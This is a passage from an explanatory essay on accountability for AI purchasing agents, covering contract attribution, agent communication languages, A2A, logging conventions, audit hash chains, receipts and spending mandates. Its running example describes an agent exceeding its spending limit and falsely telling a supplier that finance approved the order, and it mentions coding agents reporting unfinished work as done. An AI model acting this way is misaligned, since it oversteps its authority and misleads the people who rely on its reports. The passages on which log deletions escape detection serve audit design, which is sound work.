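Suppose the firm had written to the supplier in January that its purchasing agent could order up to $5,000. The order would still be attributable to the firm, because attribution depends on whose action it was, not on whether it was allowed. But the supplier could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to place it. A court that treats the agent as a tool would probably reach the same result by reading the order together with the January letter.

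Article 8 gives the firm limited help, because the firm must also show that it could not reasonably have expected the order. If the limit was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the supplier can argue that any sensible user knows such software sometimes ignores its instructions. The firm would have a better case if it had programmed a hard limit that failed for some obscure reason. The size of the excess, only 8% of the limit, may also weaken the firm's case. During the drafting, delegates described unexpected actions as ones where the party would have refused the contract or agreed only on fundamentally different terms. The firm would have bought 416 units for $4,992, and a court might not consider 34 more units a fundamental difference.

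The message "finance has approved this order" makes the case harder, because a supplier that knows about the limit could read it as notice that the firm had made an exception. Whether the supplier may read it that way depends partly on whether the law treats the software as an agent or a tool, which is disputed. Under ordinary agency principles, an agent can't extend its own authority by claiming to have more. If the software is a tool, however, the firm itself has told the supplier that finance approved.

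The supplier may have a case even under agency law. In *First Energy v. Hungarian International Bank* (1993), a customer knew that a bank manager had no authority to approve a loan facility. The English Court of Appeal still held the bank to the deal because the manager had apparent authority to *communicate* that head office had approved it. If the firm normally uses its agent to pass on finance's decisions, the supplier could make a similar argument. The firm's best answer would be that its January letter named the only way to get an exception, such as a call from the finance director.

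If the firm isn't bound, it doesn't automatically owe for 416 units, because the agent ordered 450 and the supplier might not have offered the same price for fewer. But the firm will almost certainly lose its defence and have to pay if the warehouse takes the delivery and starts selling the goods after the manager has learned of the excess.

The promise to pay within 30 days generally becomes part of the contract if the order forms one on those terms. If the agent instead tries to change the terms of an existing contract, the same questions of attribution and authority arise.

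### Whether a label would change the result

An internal label would change neither result. If the firm logs the order as a "recommendation", the supplier has still received an order, and its beliefs can't depend on a label it never saw. Logging the order as an "execution" makes no difference either. The firm could program its software to hold every over-limit execution until a manager approves it, but the hold would protect the firm even without the label.

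The label may still matter as evidence if the supplier obtains the log in a lawsuit. If the log shows that the firm paid for thirty earlier orders marked "execution, above limit", the firm could hardly argue under Article 8 that it didn't expect another. The same log might help the firm in a separate claim against the software's vendor, for example by showing that the agent repeatedly exceeded a limit the vendor had promised to enforce.

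A label that the supplier sees can change the outcome, depending on its content. "Proposal: not an order until a named person confirms it" would probably prevent a contract, since a reasonable supplier would wait for the confirmation. "Execution" by itself would only confirm what the supplier already thought. Stating the $5,000 limit would be more useful, because a supplier that hadn't known about it would then be in the same position as one that had. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that communicate the limits of an agent's authority (some payment systems use signed spending mandates).

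When the supplier also uses software, the limit might be in a data field that no person reads. A court applying Article 8 could find that the supplier should have known of the limit, particularly if its program was built to process that field. A court following the majority in *Quoine* might instead ask what the supplier's programmer knew. The parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance what the label means. Article 7 gives effect to an agreed procedure for attribution, so they could agree that an order above $5,000 is attributed to the firm only if it carries a code from finance.

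The firm also has to behave consistently with its labels. If it marks every order "proposal" but pays for a year of deliveries without confirming a single order, the supplier can reasonably start to treat the proposals as orders.

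## Earlier systems that labelled messages by speech act

In the 1980s, an office program called the Coordinator asked people to choose a speech act, such as a proposal or a promise, before they wrote a message. In the 1990s, researchers designed languages for software agents in which every message began with the name of its speech act. Those languages never spread widely, and some of the reasons would also apply to labels on the outputs of today's agents.

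### KQML and FIPA-ACL

The agents of the 1990s followed rules and plans that programmers had written by hand, and they exchanged short formal messages. Each message began with a word such as `inform` or `request`, called its performative. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, was the first language for such messages that many research projects shared. It came out of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A KQML message might read `(tell :sender warehouse :receiver purchasing :content "stock 120")`. The receiving program used the first word to identify the message as a report rather than a question.

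Projects soon developed their own dialects of KQML, so their agents misread each other's messages. Many agents also sent nearly every message as some variant of `tell`, so the label did little to distinguish one message from another.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, tried to prevent this with a standard that gave every act a formal definition. FIPA's library of acts for its language, FIPA-ACL, has 22 entries, including `inform`, `request`, `propose`, `agree`, `refuse` and `failure` (FIPA, 2002). An agent does not have to support every act, but it must use the ones it supports as the library defines them.

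In one of FIPA's examples, agent i asks agent j to deliver a box, and j agrees but gives the job a low priority. The reply has these fields:

| Field | Value | What it tells the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | `agree` | The sender agrees to do something |
| `:sender` | j | Who agrees |
| `:receiver` | i | Who asked |
| `:content`, first part | `deliver box017 (loc 12 19)` | The action: take box 17 to a certain location |
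| `:content`, second part | `priority order567 low` | The condition that j attaches |
| `:in-reply-to` | `order567` | Which request this answers |
| `:protocol` | `fipa-request` | Which pattern of conversation the two are following |
| `:language` | `fipa-sl` | Which formal language the content is in |

The performative is separate from the content, as F is from p in Searle's notation. A program can therefore collect every agreement agent j has made without working out what j agreed to.

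### The conditions for "inform"

FIPA defines its acts by what the sender believes and intends. When agent i informs agent j of a proposition φ, the definition has two parts:

Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either that φ is true or that φ is false, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but leans towards one of them. In words, the sender believes φ, does not think the receiver already has a view on it, and intends the receiver to believe it. The sender doesn't have to find out what the receiver thinks. Whether the receiver then believes φ depends on how much it trusts the sender.

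If the purchasing agent sent "finance has approved this order" as an `inform` without believing it, the message would break the first condition. FIPA assumes that agents are sincere. It acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might have reasons not to be, such as protecting confidential information, but leaves those cases out of the specification. That is a large omission for a language that buyers and sellers might use to negotiate.

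The condition about the receiver's views causes problems even between honest agents. Suppose the two sides have agreed on $12 a unit, and the purchasing agent closes the negotiation with "so the price is $12". The message isn't an `inform`, because the purchasing agent knows that the supplier already believes it, and it isn't a `confirm`, because that act requires the sender to think the receiver is uncertain. Yet people often restate agreed terms to prevent later disputes.

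The definition of `agree` is weaker than the word suggests:

⟨i, agree(j, a, φ)⟩ ≡ ⟨i, inform(j, Iᵢ Done(a, φ))⟩

Under this definition, an agent that agrees to an action *a* informs the other agent that it intends to do *a* once condition φ holds. If the purchasing agent agrees on Monday to pay a supplier $5,400 and drops the intention on Tuesday, Monday's message still satisfies the definition because the agent truthfully reported its intention at the time, although the supplier wants a commitment to pay.

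FIPA's acts don't match the four labels either. Like Searle's assertives, `inform` covers the stock count, the forecast and the claim about finance. FIPA has no act for advice, since `propose` covers only actions that the sender offers to perform. The purchasing agent would have to send the manager its advice to order 450 units as a `request` or an `inform`.

### Why nobody could check compliance

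Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could determine that an agent was using such a language correctly. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, thought that for definitions like FIPA's the answer was no. The argument, which Singh sets out in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999), runs roughly as follows:

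1. Agents from different companies need rules that someone can check.
2. Under FIPA's definition, an agent uses `inform` correctly only if it believes what it sends.
3. An outsider sees the agent's messages but not its internal construction.
4. Even someone who knew every detail of the construction couldn't settle which beliefs the agent has, because current theories don't pick out a unique set.
5. Nobody can therefore establish whether an agent complies.

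Kibble points out in *Communication Breakdown?* that the "beliefs" of such agents are data structures that represent some aspects of the world. A firm could therefore try to avoid step 4 by declaring that its agent believes whatever is in a particular table. Its own engineers could then check each message against that table, but the supplier can't see it, and the supplier's agent may be built without one.

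Developers could also use the performatives without applying their formal definitions. JADE, a long-standing platform for building agents that exchanged FIPA messages, did not explicitly take the formal meanings into account, according to the programmer's guide to one of its add-ons. The add-on's basic checks were for consistency. For example, they prevented an agent from sending an `inform` whose content was an action rather than a proposition, but checks of this kind can't detect a lie.

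### Commitments instead of beliefs

Singh proposed defining each message by the public commitments it creates. Raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid, and clicking "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge, whatever the person intended. Courts take much the same approach when they ask what a reasonable person would have understood from an order.

Singh writes C(x, y, p) for "x is committed to y that p". Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he holds that anyone who sends a message claims that it is true, that it is sincere and that they are justified in sending it. Each claim becomes a commitment. In the table, B stands for believing and I for intending, and RFp means that p will in fact come about.

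| Message | Truth | Sincerity | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| `inform`: "finance has approved this order" | C(x, y, p): finance has approved it | C(x, y, xBp): the sender believes so | The sender has reason to know |
| `promise`: "we will pay within 30 days" | C(x, y, RFp): the payment will arrive | C(x, y, xIFp): the sender intends to pay | The sender can make the payment happen |

The sender owes the first two commitments to the receiver and the third to the group in which they are dealing, such as a marketplace with its own rules. A request binds the receiver only if the receiver accepts it or has already agreed to honour such requests, because nobody can oblige another party just by asking.

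With these definitions, an observer can keep a list of open commitments, adding one when a message creates it and removing it when someone fulfils it. If the 30 days pass and no money has arrived, the observer knows that the sender has broken its promise, without having seen any of its code. (The six-part notation for the promise to pay belongs to the same line of research.)

Singh accepts that some commitments are easier to check than others. Anyone can challenge a claim of fact, and whoever runs the group can check a claim to have authority. But an outsider can infer what an agent believes only from its other behaviour, and Singh thinks such inferences are too unreliable to use among agents built by strangers.

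The change helps more with promises than with statements, because the supplier still can't verify the message about finance on its own. But the supplier can demand the approval record instead of evidence of what a program believes. The two definitions also treat honest mistakes differently. If a fault makes the approval system show "approved" and the agent believes this and passes it on, the agent meets FIPA's condition on belief, but under Singh's definition it has broken its commitment and has to put things right.

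Singh's debtor is the agent itself, so a record meant to help the supplier would also have to name the firm.

Avoiding mental states entirely is hard. Kibble describes Brandom's version of the idea, in which each party to a conversation keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to, including whatever follows from their claims. In principle, this can be done without referring to beliefs or desires, but Kibble observes that Brandom regularly slips back into talking about them, particularly when discussing intentions.

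### The Coordinator

More than a decade before Singh's paper, the Coordinator, a program that Action Technologies sold for office PCs, tracked commitments between people. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Fernando Flores developed the theory behind it. *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) explains how it worked.

To ask finance to approve an order, for example, a purchasing manager would pick "Request" from a menu, name the recipient and type the request. The program offered three optional dates, for a reply, for completion and for a reminder. When someone in finance chose to answer, another menu listed the responses available at that point, such as "Promise", "Counter-offer", "Decline" and "Report-completion". A "Free-form" option covered comments and questions that fitted none of the others.

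Users supplied the force of each message, and the program did not interpret the text. A request could consist of the single word "Noon?" if the two people often went to lunch together. By keeping track of the force, the program could list the promises that were due or the requests that nobody had answered.

The underlying model also defined when work was finished. After a request and a promise, the person doing the work reported that it was done, but the conversation ended successfully only when the requester declared themselves satisfied. If they didn't, it returned to the stage where the promise was still open. In practice, people could assume the requester was satisfied if enough time passed without a complaint.

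Singh later pointed out that an earlier commitment can make some of these steps unnecessary. If finance has already agreed to handle every request from purchasing, each request creates a commitment without a separate promise.

### Suchman's objection and Winograd's reply

Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox in Palo Alto, attacked the program's whole approach. Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, which a journal published in revised form in 1994, argued along these lines:

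1. People work out the meaning of what they say together. A speaker may change course in mid-sentence because of how a listener reacts, so an utterance has no fixed intention waiting for someone to label it.
2. The Coordinator avoids this difficulty by making users label their own messages from a list that someone else drew up.
3. Systems of categories are ways of keeping order. The sociologist Harvey Sacks had described how teenagers, a category that adults had assigned to them, invented "hotrodders" for themselves and decided who belonged.
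4. The labels leave a record with which members of an organisation can call each other to account, much like a bookkeeper's ledger.
5. The program therefore helps to control the people it categorises, while its designers present it as a neutral improvement in communication.

Suchman supported the last step with the designers' own statement that the Coordinator worked best where people were confident of their position and lines of authority were clear. She concluded that it reproduced an existing order. She also cited field reports that users adopted some features and ignored others, which suggested to her that the product's success might be due more to its flexibility than to its theory.

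Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, paying for purchases with the cash in it and putting his takings back. That stopped working as the business grew, because he and the tax authorities needed to know what the money was for. Standard bookkeeping restricts people, but it also lets strangers match their accounts and carry out a deal. Winograd thought explicit requests and promises did the same for large organisations whose members rarely meet.

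He conceded that explicit labels suit some settings better than others. They had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than among researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. He also conceded that the people whose work a system represents have to help design it, and that no representation captures everything that matters to them.

In a further response, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) explained that she was concerned with who defines categories and who gets categorised, and didn't object to categories as such. Even if the Coordinator made an organisation more effective, she would still ask whose idea of effectiveness it served. She credited another participant, Michael Lynch, with separating two claims that the debate had treated as one: that the program reveals a structure already present in people's conversations, and that it gives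 them a useful structure that others can hold them to.

Suchman's case is strong against the first claim and less conclusive against the second. Bookkeeping categories are useful even though they don't describe what money means to anyone. Suchman worked mainly from the designers' texts, as she acknowledged, and didn't study the Coordinator in use. But Winograd's bookkeeping analogy doesn't answer her question about who benefits, because a ledger also gives an owner power over the employee who handles the cash.

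### Why the languages lost ground

Singh (2018) describes the agent languages as "not widely adopted" in the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*. He would keep their high-level abstractions and discard the definitions based on mental states. These definitions can't be the only cause of the languages' limited adoption, since JADE's developers built a platform without enforcing them.

The vocabulary was also too small. *An Approach to Broaden the Semantic Coverage of ACL Speech Acts* (Jiang and Huhns, 2005) reports that developers needed ad hoc performatives for some kinds of interaction that FIPA's didn't support. It also cites a finding that the specification was ambiguous and inconsistent. The paper proposes categories derived from a classification of about 4,800 speech-act verbs, compared with the 20 to 30 in existing languages. This scheme had not yet been deployed, and a developer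 may well doubt that two companies would choose the same category from such a large set.

Language models then removed much of the practical need for formal messages, because agents can now read ordinary sentences. *Contemporary Agent Technology* presents this flexibility as a benefit but raises the question of how such agents will avoid the misunderstandings that formal languages were meant to prevent.

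### What A2A kept and dropped

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different developers work together. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and the project joined the foundation that August, alongside MCP. The protocol standardises the Agent Card, which describes what an agent can do and how to reach it; the Task, which is a unit of work; the Message, which is one turn of communication; and the Artifact, which is what a task produces.

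None of the four is a speech act. HexDocs' *A2A.Message*, the documentation for one A2A software library, lists every field of a message, which allows a comparison with FIPA's:

| In FIPA-ACL | In A2A |
|---|---|
| A performative on every message | No equivalent. The `role` field shows only whether a message comes from the "user" or the "agent" |
| Content in a formal language, with a named vocabulary | Parts that contain text, files or structured data |
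| Identifiers for the conversation and the message being answered | Identifiers for the context and the task |
| `failure` as a kind of message | "Failed" as a state of the task |
| `cancel` as a kind of message | Cancelling as an operation on the task |

In A2A, the purchasing agent's claim about finance and its promise to pay would therefore differ only in their wording. A developer could add a speech-act label in the `metadata` field, but the supplier's software could process it correctly only if both sides had agreed on its meaning.

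A2A handles some of the old performatives as operations on tasks instead of as message labels. In FIPA, the sender of a `cancel` message only tells the receiver that it no longer wants an action done, and the receiver is free to carry on. In A2A, cancelling is a command, and Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* explains that if the agent supports it, the client should expect no more updates on the task. A command like this is easier to check than a label, because the task's state either changes or it doesn't. This approach works for the few acts that concern the task itself, but not for a statement or a promise about something else.

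The protocol also avoids the dispute about beliefs. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* makes "opaque execution" a principle, meaning that agents can collaborate without having to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. Singh and Wooldridge had argued that outsiders can't see inside an agent, and A2A is designed so that they don't need to.

A2A lacks a useful feature of the Coordinator, a state for the requester's acceptance of finished work. An A2A task can be marked "completed" based only on a report from the agent that did the work. Coding agents often report work as done when it isn't, so a firm would be wise to add an acceptance step itself.

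### Which objections apply to software

The verifiability objection is at least as strong for language models as it was for older agents, which often had a table of beliefs that an engineer could read. *Contemporary Agent Technology* notes that a language model has no database of facts to update, because its knowledge is implicit in its network's weights. Research on internal activity that tracks truth may eventually help the model's developer, but a supplier reading an e-mail cannot see that activity. A label that means "the agent believes this" or "the agent intends this" would therefore be uncheckable. Labels defined by outside facts, such as "observation" and "execution", can mostly be checked.

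FIPA's assumption that agents are sincere is no safer now, since a buyer's agent and a seller's agent still have opposing aims. The promise detector's poor agreement with DailyDialog's labels suggests that dialects also remain a risk.

Suchman's point about meaning partly applies to AI agents. The purchasing agent can label "450 units should cover the month" a forecast, and the supplier may still take it for an order and start packing. The label is evidence of what the sender meant, but the two sides may still have to settle whether the message was a forecast or an order.

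Her political objection applies only when there is someone to control. Office workers had the burden of choosing from a menu before every message, and being held to the choice could harm them. Filling in an extra field is trivial for a program. An agent also has no categories of its own to defend and, if Butlin and Viebahn are right about chatbots, no interests that a label could harm.

The objection applies again, however, when an agent's records include people. A log that marks an output as a recommendation may also record which manager approved it and how many seconds the approval took. The manager is then in much the same position as a user of the Coordinator, held accountable through a record whose categories someone else chose.

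## What agent logs record today

Designers of logging formats choose most of the categories in an agent's log, and they do so to find faults, measure costs or detect tampering. Their formats usually record which tool an agent called and whether the call succeeded. But OpenTelemetry, a general monitoring project, and three proposals from 2026 all lack a field that separates advice from an assertion, or an assertion from a promise.

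### OpenTelemetry's operation names

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives developers common names for what their programs record, so that monitoring tools from different companies can read the same data. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation from start to finish. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight names for AI operations:

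| Operation | What the span covers |
|---|---|
| `chat`, `generate_content`, `text_completion` | A request for output from a model |
| `embeddings` | Turning text into numbers, often for search |
| `retrieval` | A search, for example of a collection of documents |
| `execute_tool` | Running a tool |
| `create_agent`, `invoke_agent` | Setting up an agent, or calling one |

These names partly separate observation from execution. If the purchasing agent searches a store of supplier documents, the span is a `retrieval`, and if it places an order, the span is an `execute_tool`. But reading the stock count through an ordinary database tool would probably also be an `execute_tool`. An investigator would then have to rely on the tool's name, which is usually enough to tell the two apart, as with `get_stock` and `place_order`, but not with a general e-mail tool.

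Logs record even less detail about the text a model writes. The examples in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* mark each part of a model's output as "text" or "tool_call". Another field, for output type, records whether the output is text, JSON or an image. The 8-day forecast and the advice to order 450 units would both be recorded as text.

The log may not contain the words. Recording messages is optional and off by default because they often contain personal information, but the conventions recommend recording the number of tokens, the units of text that models process. A log with the default settings could therefore show the length of the advice to the manager but not its content.

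The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. Work continues, and OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents write the code that records these spans and engineers review it.

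The names in OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI keep changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.40 added `retrieval`, and version 1.41 added `invoke_workflow`. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software uses version 1.36 or earlier not to switch to a newer version by default, so logs from two firms may describe the same operation differently.

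### Seven action types in the Agent Audit Trail

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a format designed for audits. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Individuals can submit such drafts without the IETF's endorsement, and each one expires after six months. Sharif's expired on 29 September 2026. Every record has one of seven action types:

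| Action type | When the agent logs it | Example from the purchasing run |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_call` | It calls a tool | It asks for the stock count |
| `tool_response` | The tool answers | The tool returns 120 |
| `decision` | It makes a decision by itself | It settles on 450 units |
| `delegation` | It gives work to another agent | It tells a second agent to place the order |
| `escalation` | It refers something to a person or a higher authority | It asks the manager to approve $5,400 |
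| `error` | Something goes wrong | The ordering system rejects its password |
| `lifecycle` | It starts, stops, pauses or changes its settings | The run begins |

The `escalation` record type comes closest to one of the four labels, because it marks the points where the agent left a decision to someone else. The `decision` type is much vaguer. Its records can include the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered, but the suggested subtypes are "route", "approve", "reject", "classify" and "generate", and "generate" covers advice, assertions and promises alike. If the agent sends any of these by e-mail, the record may just be a `tool_call`.

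To protect privacy, the format bans raw inputs and outputs from the trail and stores hashes instead. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. If the supplier presents an e-mail promising payment, the firm can check whether the text matches what the agent sent, but only if it can reconstruct the exact input to the e-mail tool. Hashes can't be searched for promises, so a firm that wants to search for them must keep the messages in a separate system, linked by record number.

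Hashing also does little to hide a value that is easy to guess. If only the dollar amount of an order is hashed, anyone can hash every whole-dollar amount up to $10,000 and look for a match. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) therefore allows hashes that also depend on a secret key.

### How the formats would record the purchasing run

Toraman's draft and Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026) define receipts, which are signed records of single actions that others can check for alteration. Both drafts are individual proposals, not standards, and Farley's expired on 27 October 2026. The main kind of receipt in Farley's format gives the tool's name and whether a policy allowed, denied or rate-limited the call. Toraman's format adds a risk class and whether the action is reversible.

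The table shows how the six outputs would probably appear, assuming that the agent sends messages to the supplier by e-mail and replies to its manager directly:

| Output | OpenTelemetry | Agent Audit Trail | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads that 120 units are in stock | `execute_tool` | `tool_call` and `tool_response` | Use of the stock tool |
| Works out that the stock lasts 8 days | Part of a `chat` | Perhaps a `decision` | None |
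| Advises ordering 450 units | Text in a `chat` | Perhaps a `decision` | None |
| "Finance has approved this order" | `execute_tool` | `tool_call` and `tool_response` | Use of the e-mail tool |
| Places the order | `execute_tool` | `tool_call` and `tool_response` | Use of the ordering tool |
| "We will pay within 30 days" | `execute_tool` | `tool_call` and `tool_response` | Use of the e-mail tool |

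An investigator can use the tool names to find the order and the stock lookup in any of these formats. The claim about finance and the promise to pay have identical entries in every column except those for times and hashes.

Unlike the other formats, Farley's has a receipt that can record whether a policy blocked a call or the agent refused to make it. If the ordering system blocked the $5,400 order, the firm knows that its limit works, but an agent that declined to place the order might not decline next time.

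### A hash chain with three records

Sharif's and Toraman's formats both link their records in a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. Sharif's formula for record N is:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS puts a record into a standard form, so that the same data always produces the same bytes. SHA-256 computes the hash of those bytes, and "hex" writes it as 64 characters. Suppose the purchasing agent's log has three records (the hashes are invented and shortened):

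| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The session starts | None | 5b1e… |
| 1 | Order for 450 units | 5b1e… | c904… |
| 2 | "We will pay within 30 days" | c904… | 71ad… |

The logging software builds the chain as follows:

1. It writes record 0 and leaves the field for the previous hash empty.
2. It computes the hash of record 0 and stores it in record 1.
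3. It computes the hash of record 1, including the stored 5b1e…, and stores the result in record 2.

Sharif's format also allows signatures. Before adding the next record, the software hashes the current one, signs that hash with the agent's secret key and adds the signature to the record. The hash stored in the next record then covers the signature too.

To check the chain, an auditor recomputes each hash and compares it with the one stored in the following record. This catches some kinds of tampering but not others:

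| Change to the log | Hashes only | Hashes and signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Change 450 to 416 in record 1 | Detected, because record 1 no longer matches c904… | Detected |
| Remove record 1 | Detected, because record 2 doesn't contain the hash of record 0 | Detected |
| Change record 1 and update the hash in record 2 | Not detected | Detected, unless the culprit has the key |
| Change record 2 | Not detected | Detected, unless the culprit has the key |
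| Remove record 2 | Not detected | Not detected |

Removing the last record, which contains the promise to pay, leaves no trace because each record refers only to the one before it. Records 0 and 1 still match, and their signatures are still valid. Signatures also offer little protection against the firm, which normally controls the agent's key and could rewrite the whole chain.

### How to detect a missing ending

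One remedy is a closing record that gives the number of records in the session. Sharif recommends one but doesn't require it, and the draft's steps for checking a chain don't include looking for it. A crash can also leave a session without a closing record, so anyone who deletes the end of a log can plausibly blame a crash.

Toraman's draft uses checkpoints, signed statements of how far a chain of records had reached at a given moment. A checkpoint made after record 2 conflicts with a log that stops at record 1. The conflict could mean that someone deleted the ending, kept two versions of the log or signed the checkpoint by mistake, and the draft forbids checking software from naming a cause. If nobody supplies a checkpoint, the software must report that it can't determine whether the ending is missing.

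A checkpoint made after record 1 wouldn't expose the deletion of record 2. The firm could also withhold both the record and the checkpoint that covers it. Making checkpoints more often and sending them to someone else reduces this risk, but any record the firm deletes before the next checkpoint is still lost.

The firm can also register its records with an outside log. Toraman's draft builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an architecture for such logs that the IETF published in June 2026. The log's operator gives the firm a signed proof that the log contains a record. The proof doesn't guarantee that the operator shows everyone the same log, so other parties have to monitor that, and it doesn't cover records the firm never registers. Toraman reports that nobody has yet published a reproducible demonstration of registering these agent receipts with an outside service.

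The supplier's copy of the e-mail is a simpler safeguard for the promise to pay, because the firm gains little by deleting its own record while the supplier still has that copy. Records of advice to the manager are more vulnerable to deletion, because no outsider has a copy.

If data protection law requires a firm to erase a record, Sharif's format replaces the record's content with a note and keeps the original hash, so that checking software can accept the break in the chain. But anyone who can edit the stored file could copy that hash from the following record and pass off the removal of an embarrassing entry as a lawful erasure. The firm would need separate evidence, such as the erasure request, to show that a deletion was lawful.

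### What a receipt does not prove

Toraman emphasises that a valid receipt, like any cryptographic signature, doesn't prove that the agent was right or that its inputs were true. Reviewers on the IETF's SCITT mailing list also pointed out that an earlier version had used the phrase "real-world outcome" for three separate claims. The current draft separates them, and a receipt proves none of them:

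| Claim | For the $5,400 order | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A named person approved this exact action beforehand | The finance director approved 450 units at $12 | An approval signed with the director's own key and tied to this order |
| The receiving system reported a result | The supplier's system accepted the order | A signed confirmation from that system |
| The intended effect occurred | 450 units reached the warehouse | A report from an identified witness, using a test fixed in advance |

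The format's vocabulary makes the second and third claims easy to misread. Each receipt has one of seven verdicts, such as `ALLOWED`, `BLOCKED` or `EXECUTED`. `EXECUTED` means only that the agent's system sent the request or tried to. An auditor who takes it to mean that the supplier has the order could make the same mistake as the coding agents that reported "Done" after uploading their work to the wrong place.

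#### Why the signer need not be the approver

A receipt can name the person who approved an action, but the system that controls the agent writes that name and signs the receipt, usually with its own key. So a receipt could list the finance director as the approver of the $5,400 order and have a valid signature even if the director had never heard of the order.

Toraman suggests that the system issue a receipt only if the named person's key signed the approval. This would help the firm, but a later reader couldn't tell from the receipt whether the check had taken place, so the supplier would also need the signed approval. That would show that someone used the director's key to approve this order, but not that the director held the device or read the screen. The legal effect of the signature is a separate question.

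The draft also counts a signed report of the result as independent evidence only if the signer belongs to a separate organisation from whoever requested the action and whoever approved it. Software checking the report should compare the signer with both. Different keys aren't enough, because one firm can own several. The supplier's confirmation would therefore qualify, unlike a report signed by a second agent at the purchasing firm.

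#### When the record is silent

If a receipt names no approver, perhaps nobody approved the action, or perhaps the approval is in another system. Toraman requires checking software to distinguish four situations:

- nobody made a claim on the point;
- a claim may exist, but the software didn't receive acceptable evidence of it;
- the question doesn't apply to this action;
- the evidence doesn't settle the question.

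Toraman rejected a proposal to add a field to every receipt that would read "none" by default when there was no proof of a physical effect. One reason was that a default can't show whether the issuer considered the question or had never heard of it. The same objection would apply to a label field that marked every output as an assertion unless someone changed it.

### Permission given in advance

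Some formats record an agent's permissions before it acts. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, buyers give permission by cryptographically signing "mandates". A buyer who is present when the agent shops signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. To let the agent shop later without them, a buyer signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. A payment mandate shows the payment network that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

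If the purchasing firm signed an intent mandate with a $5,000 limit and the supplier received it, the supplier could see that a $5,400 order exceeded the agent's permission.

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes a broader system that checks every tool call an agent makes through MCP. A mandate has eight parts:

M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P)

These are an identifier, the principal P, the agent A, the permitted actions Σ, conditions Γ such as times of day, the period of validity V, rules D for passing authority to other agents, and the principal's signature σ_P. Each permitted action belongs to one of three classes. The agent can carry out an `auto` action by itself and needs a person's confirmation for a `confirm` action, while the system blocks and logs a `forbid` action. Part of the purchasing agent's mandate might be:

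| Tool | Condition | Class |
|---|---|---|
| `place_order` | Total of up to $5,000 | `auto` |
| `place_order` | Total above $5,000 and up to $10,000 | `confirm` |
| `send_email` | The recipient is an approved supplier | `auto` |

The $5,400 order meets the condition in the second row, so the system would hold it until a person confirmed it. Without that row, the system would refuse the order, because it denies anything the mandate doesn't cover. The decision is made without a language model. A per-order limit is not enough by itself, since the agent could split the purchase into two orders of $2,700, so Racioppi's mandates can also cap total spending over a period.

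An agent that delegates work can pass on no more authority than it has, and it can't change `confirm` to `auto` for another agent. The principal can approve a blocked action afterwards, but the log keeps the original refusal and adds the approval as a new entry.

The signed mandate identifies who allowed orders of up to $5,000 without review. This partly answers the objection that approval records shift blame to whoever clicked "allow". But the third row permits both the false claim about finance and the promise to pay. The conditions can test amounts, lists of allowed values and the first characters of an identifier, but not the meaning of a sentence. Racioppi acknowledges that a mandate limits an agent's authority but not its judgement. The system also covers only tool calls, so it would miss an acceptance typed in a chat window.

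Mandato is still being built and has no test results. It takes its name and structure from the Italian law of mandate, under which one person acts in another's name, but Racioppi says that this legal reading isn't settled doctrine.

Records that protect a buyer's privacy can make it harder to hold the buyer accountable. Farley also describes a spending receipt that shows a seller the price, whether the purchase is within budget and roughly how much of the budget the buyer has used. It leaves out the buyer's name, the exact budget and the chain of delegation, so that the seller can't raise the price to match what the buyer can afford. A supplier with only this receipt would know that someone had authorised the order but not whom to ask for payment.

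### Requirements for an audit, and their cost

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues list five requirements for a defensible audit:

| Requirement | Question | In the purchasing run |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log includes the quantity and price, not just the fact that the agent called the ordering tool |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows failed attempts, retries and approvals |
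| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | The log holds both the order total and the limit |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log links the order to the agent, its manager and any other agents involved |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Nobody can change the log unnoticed |

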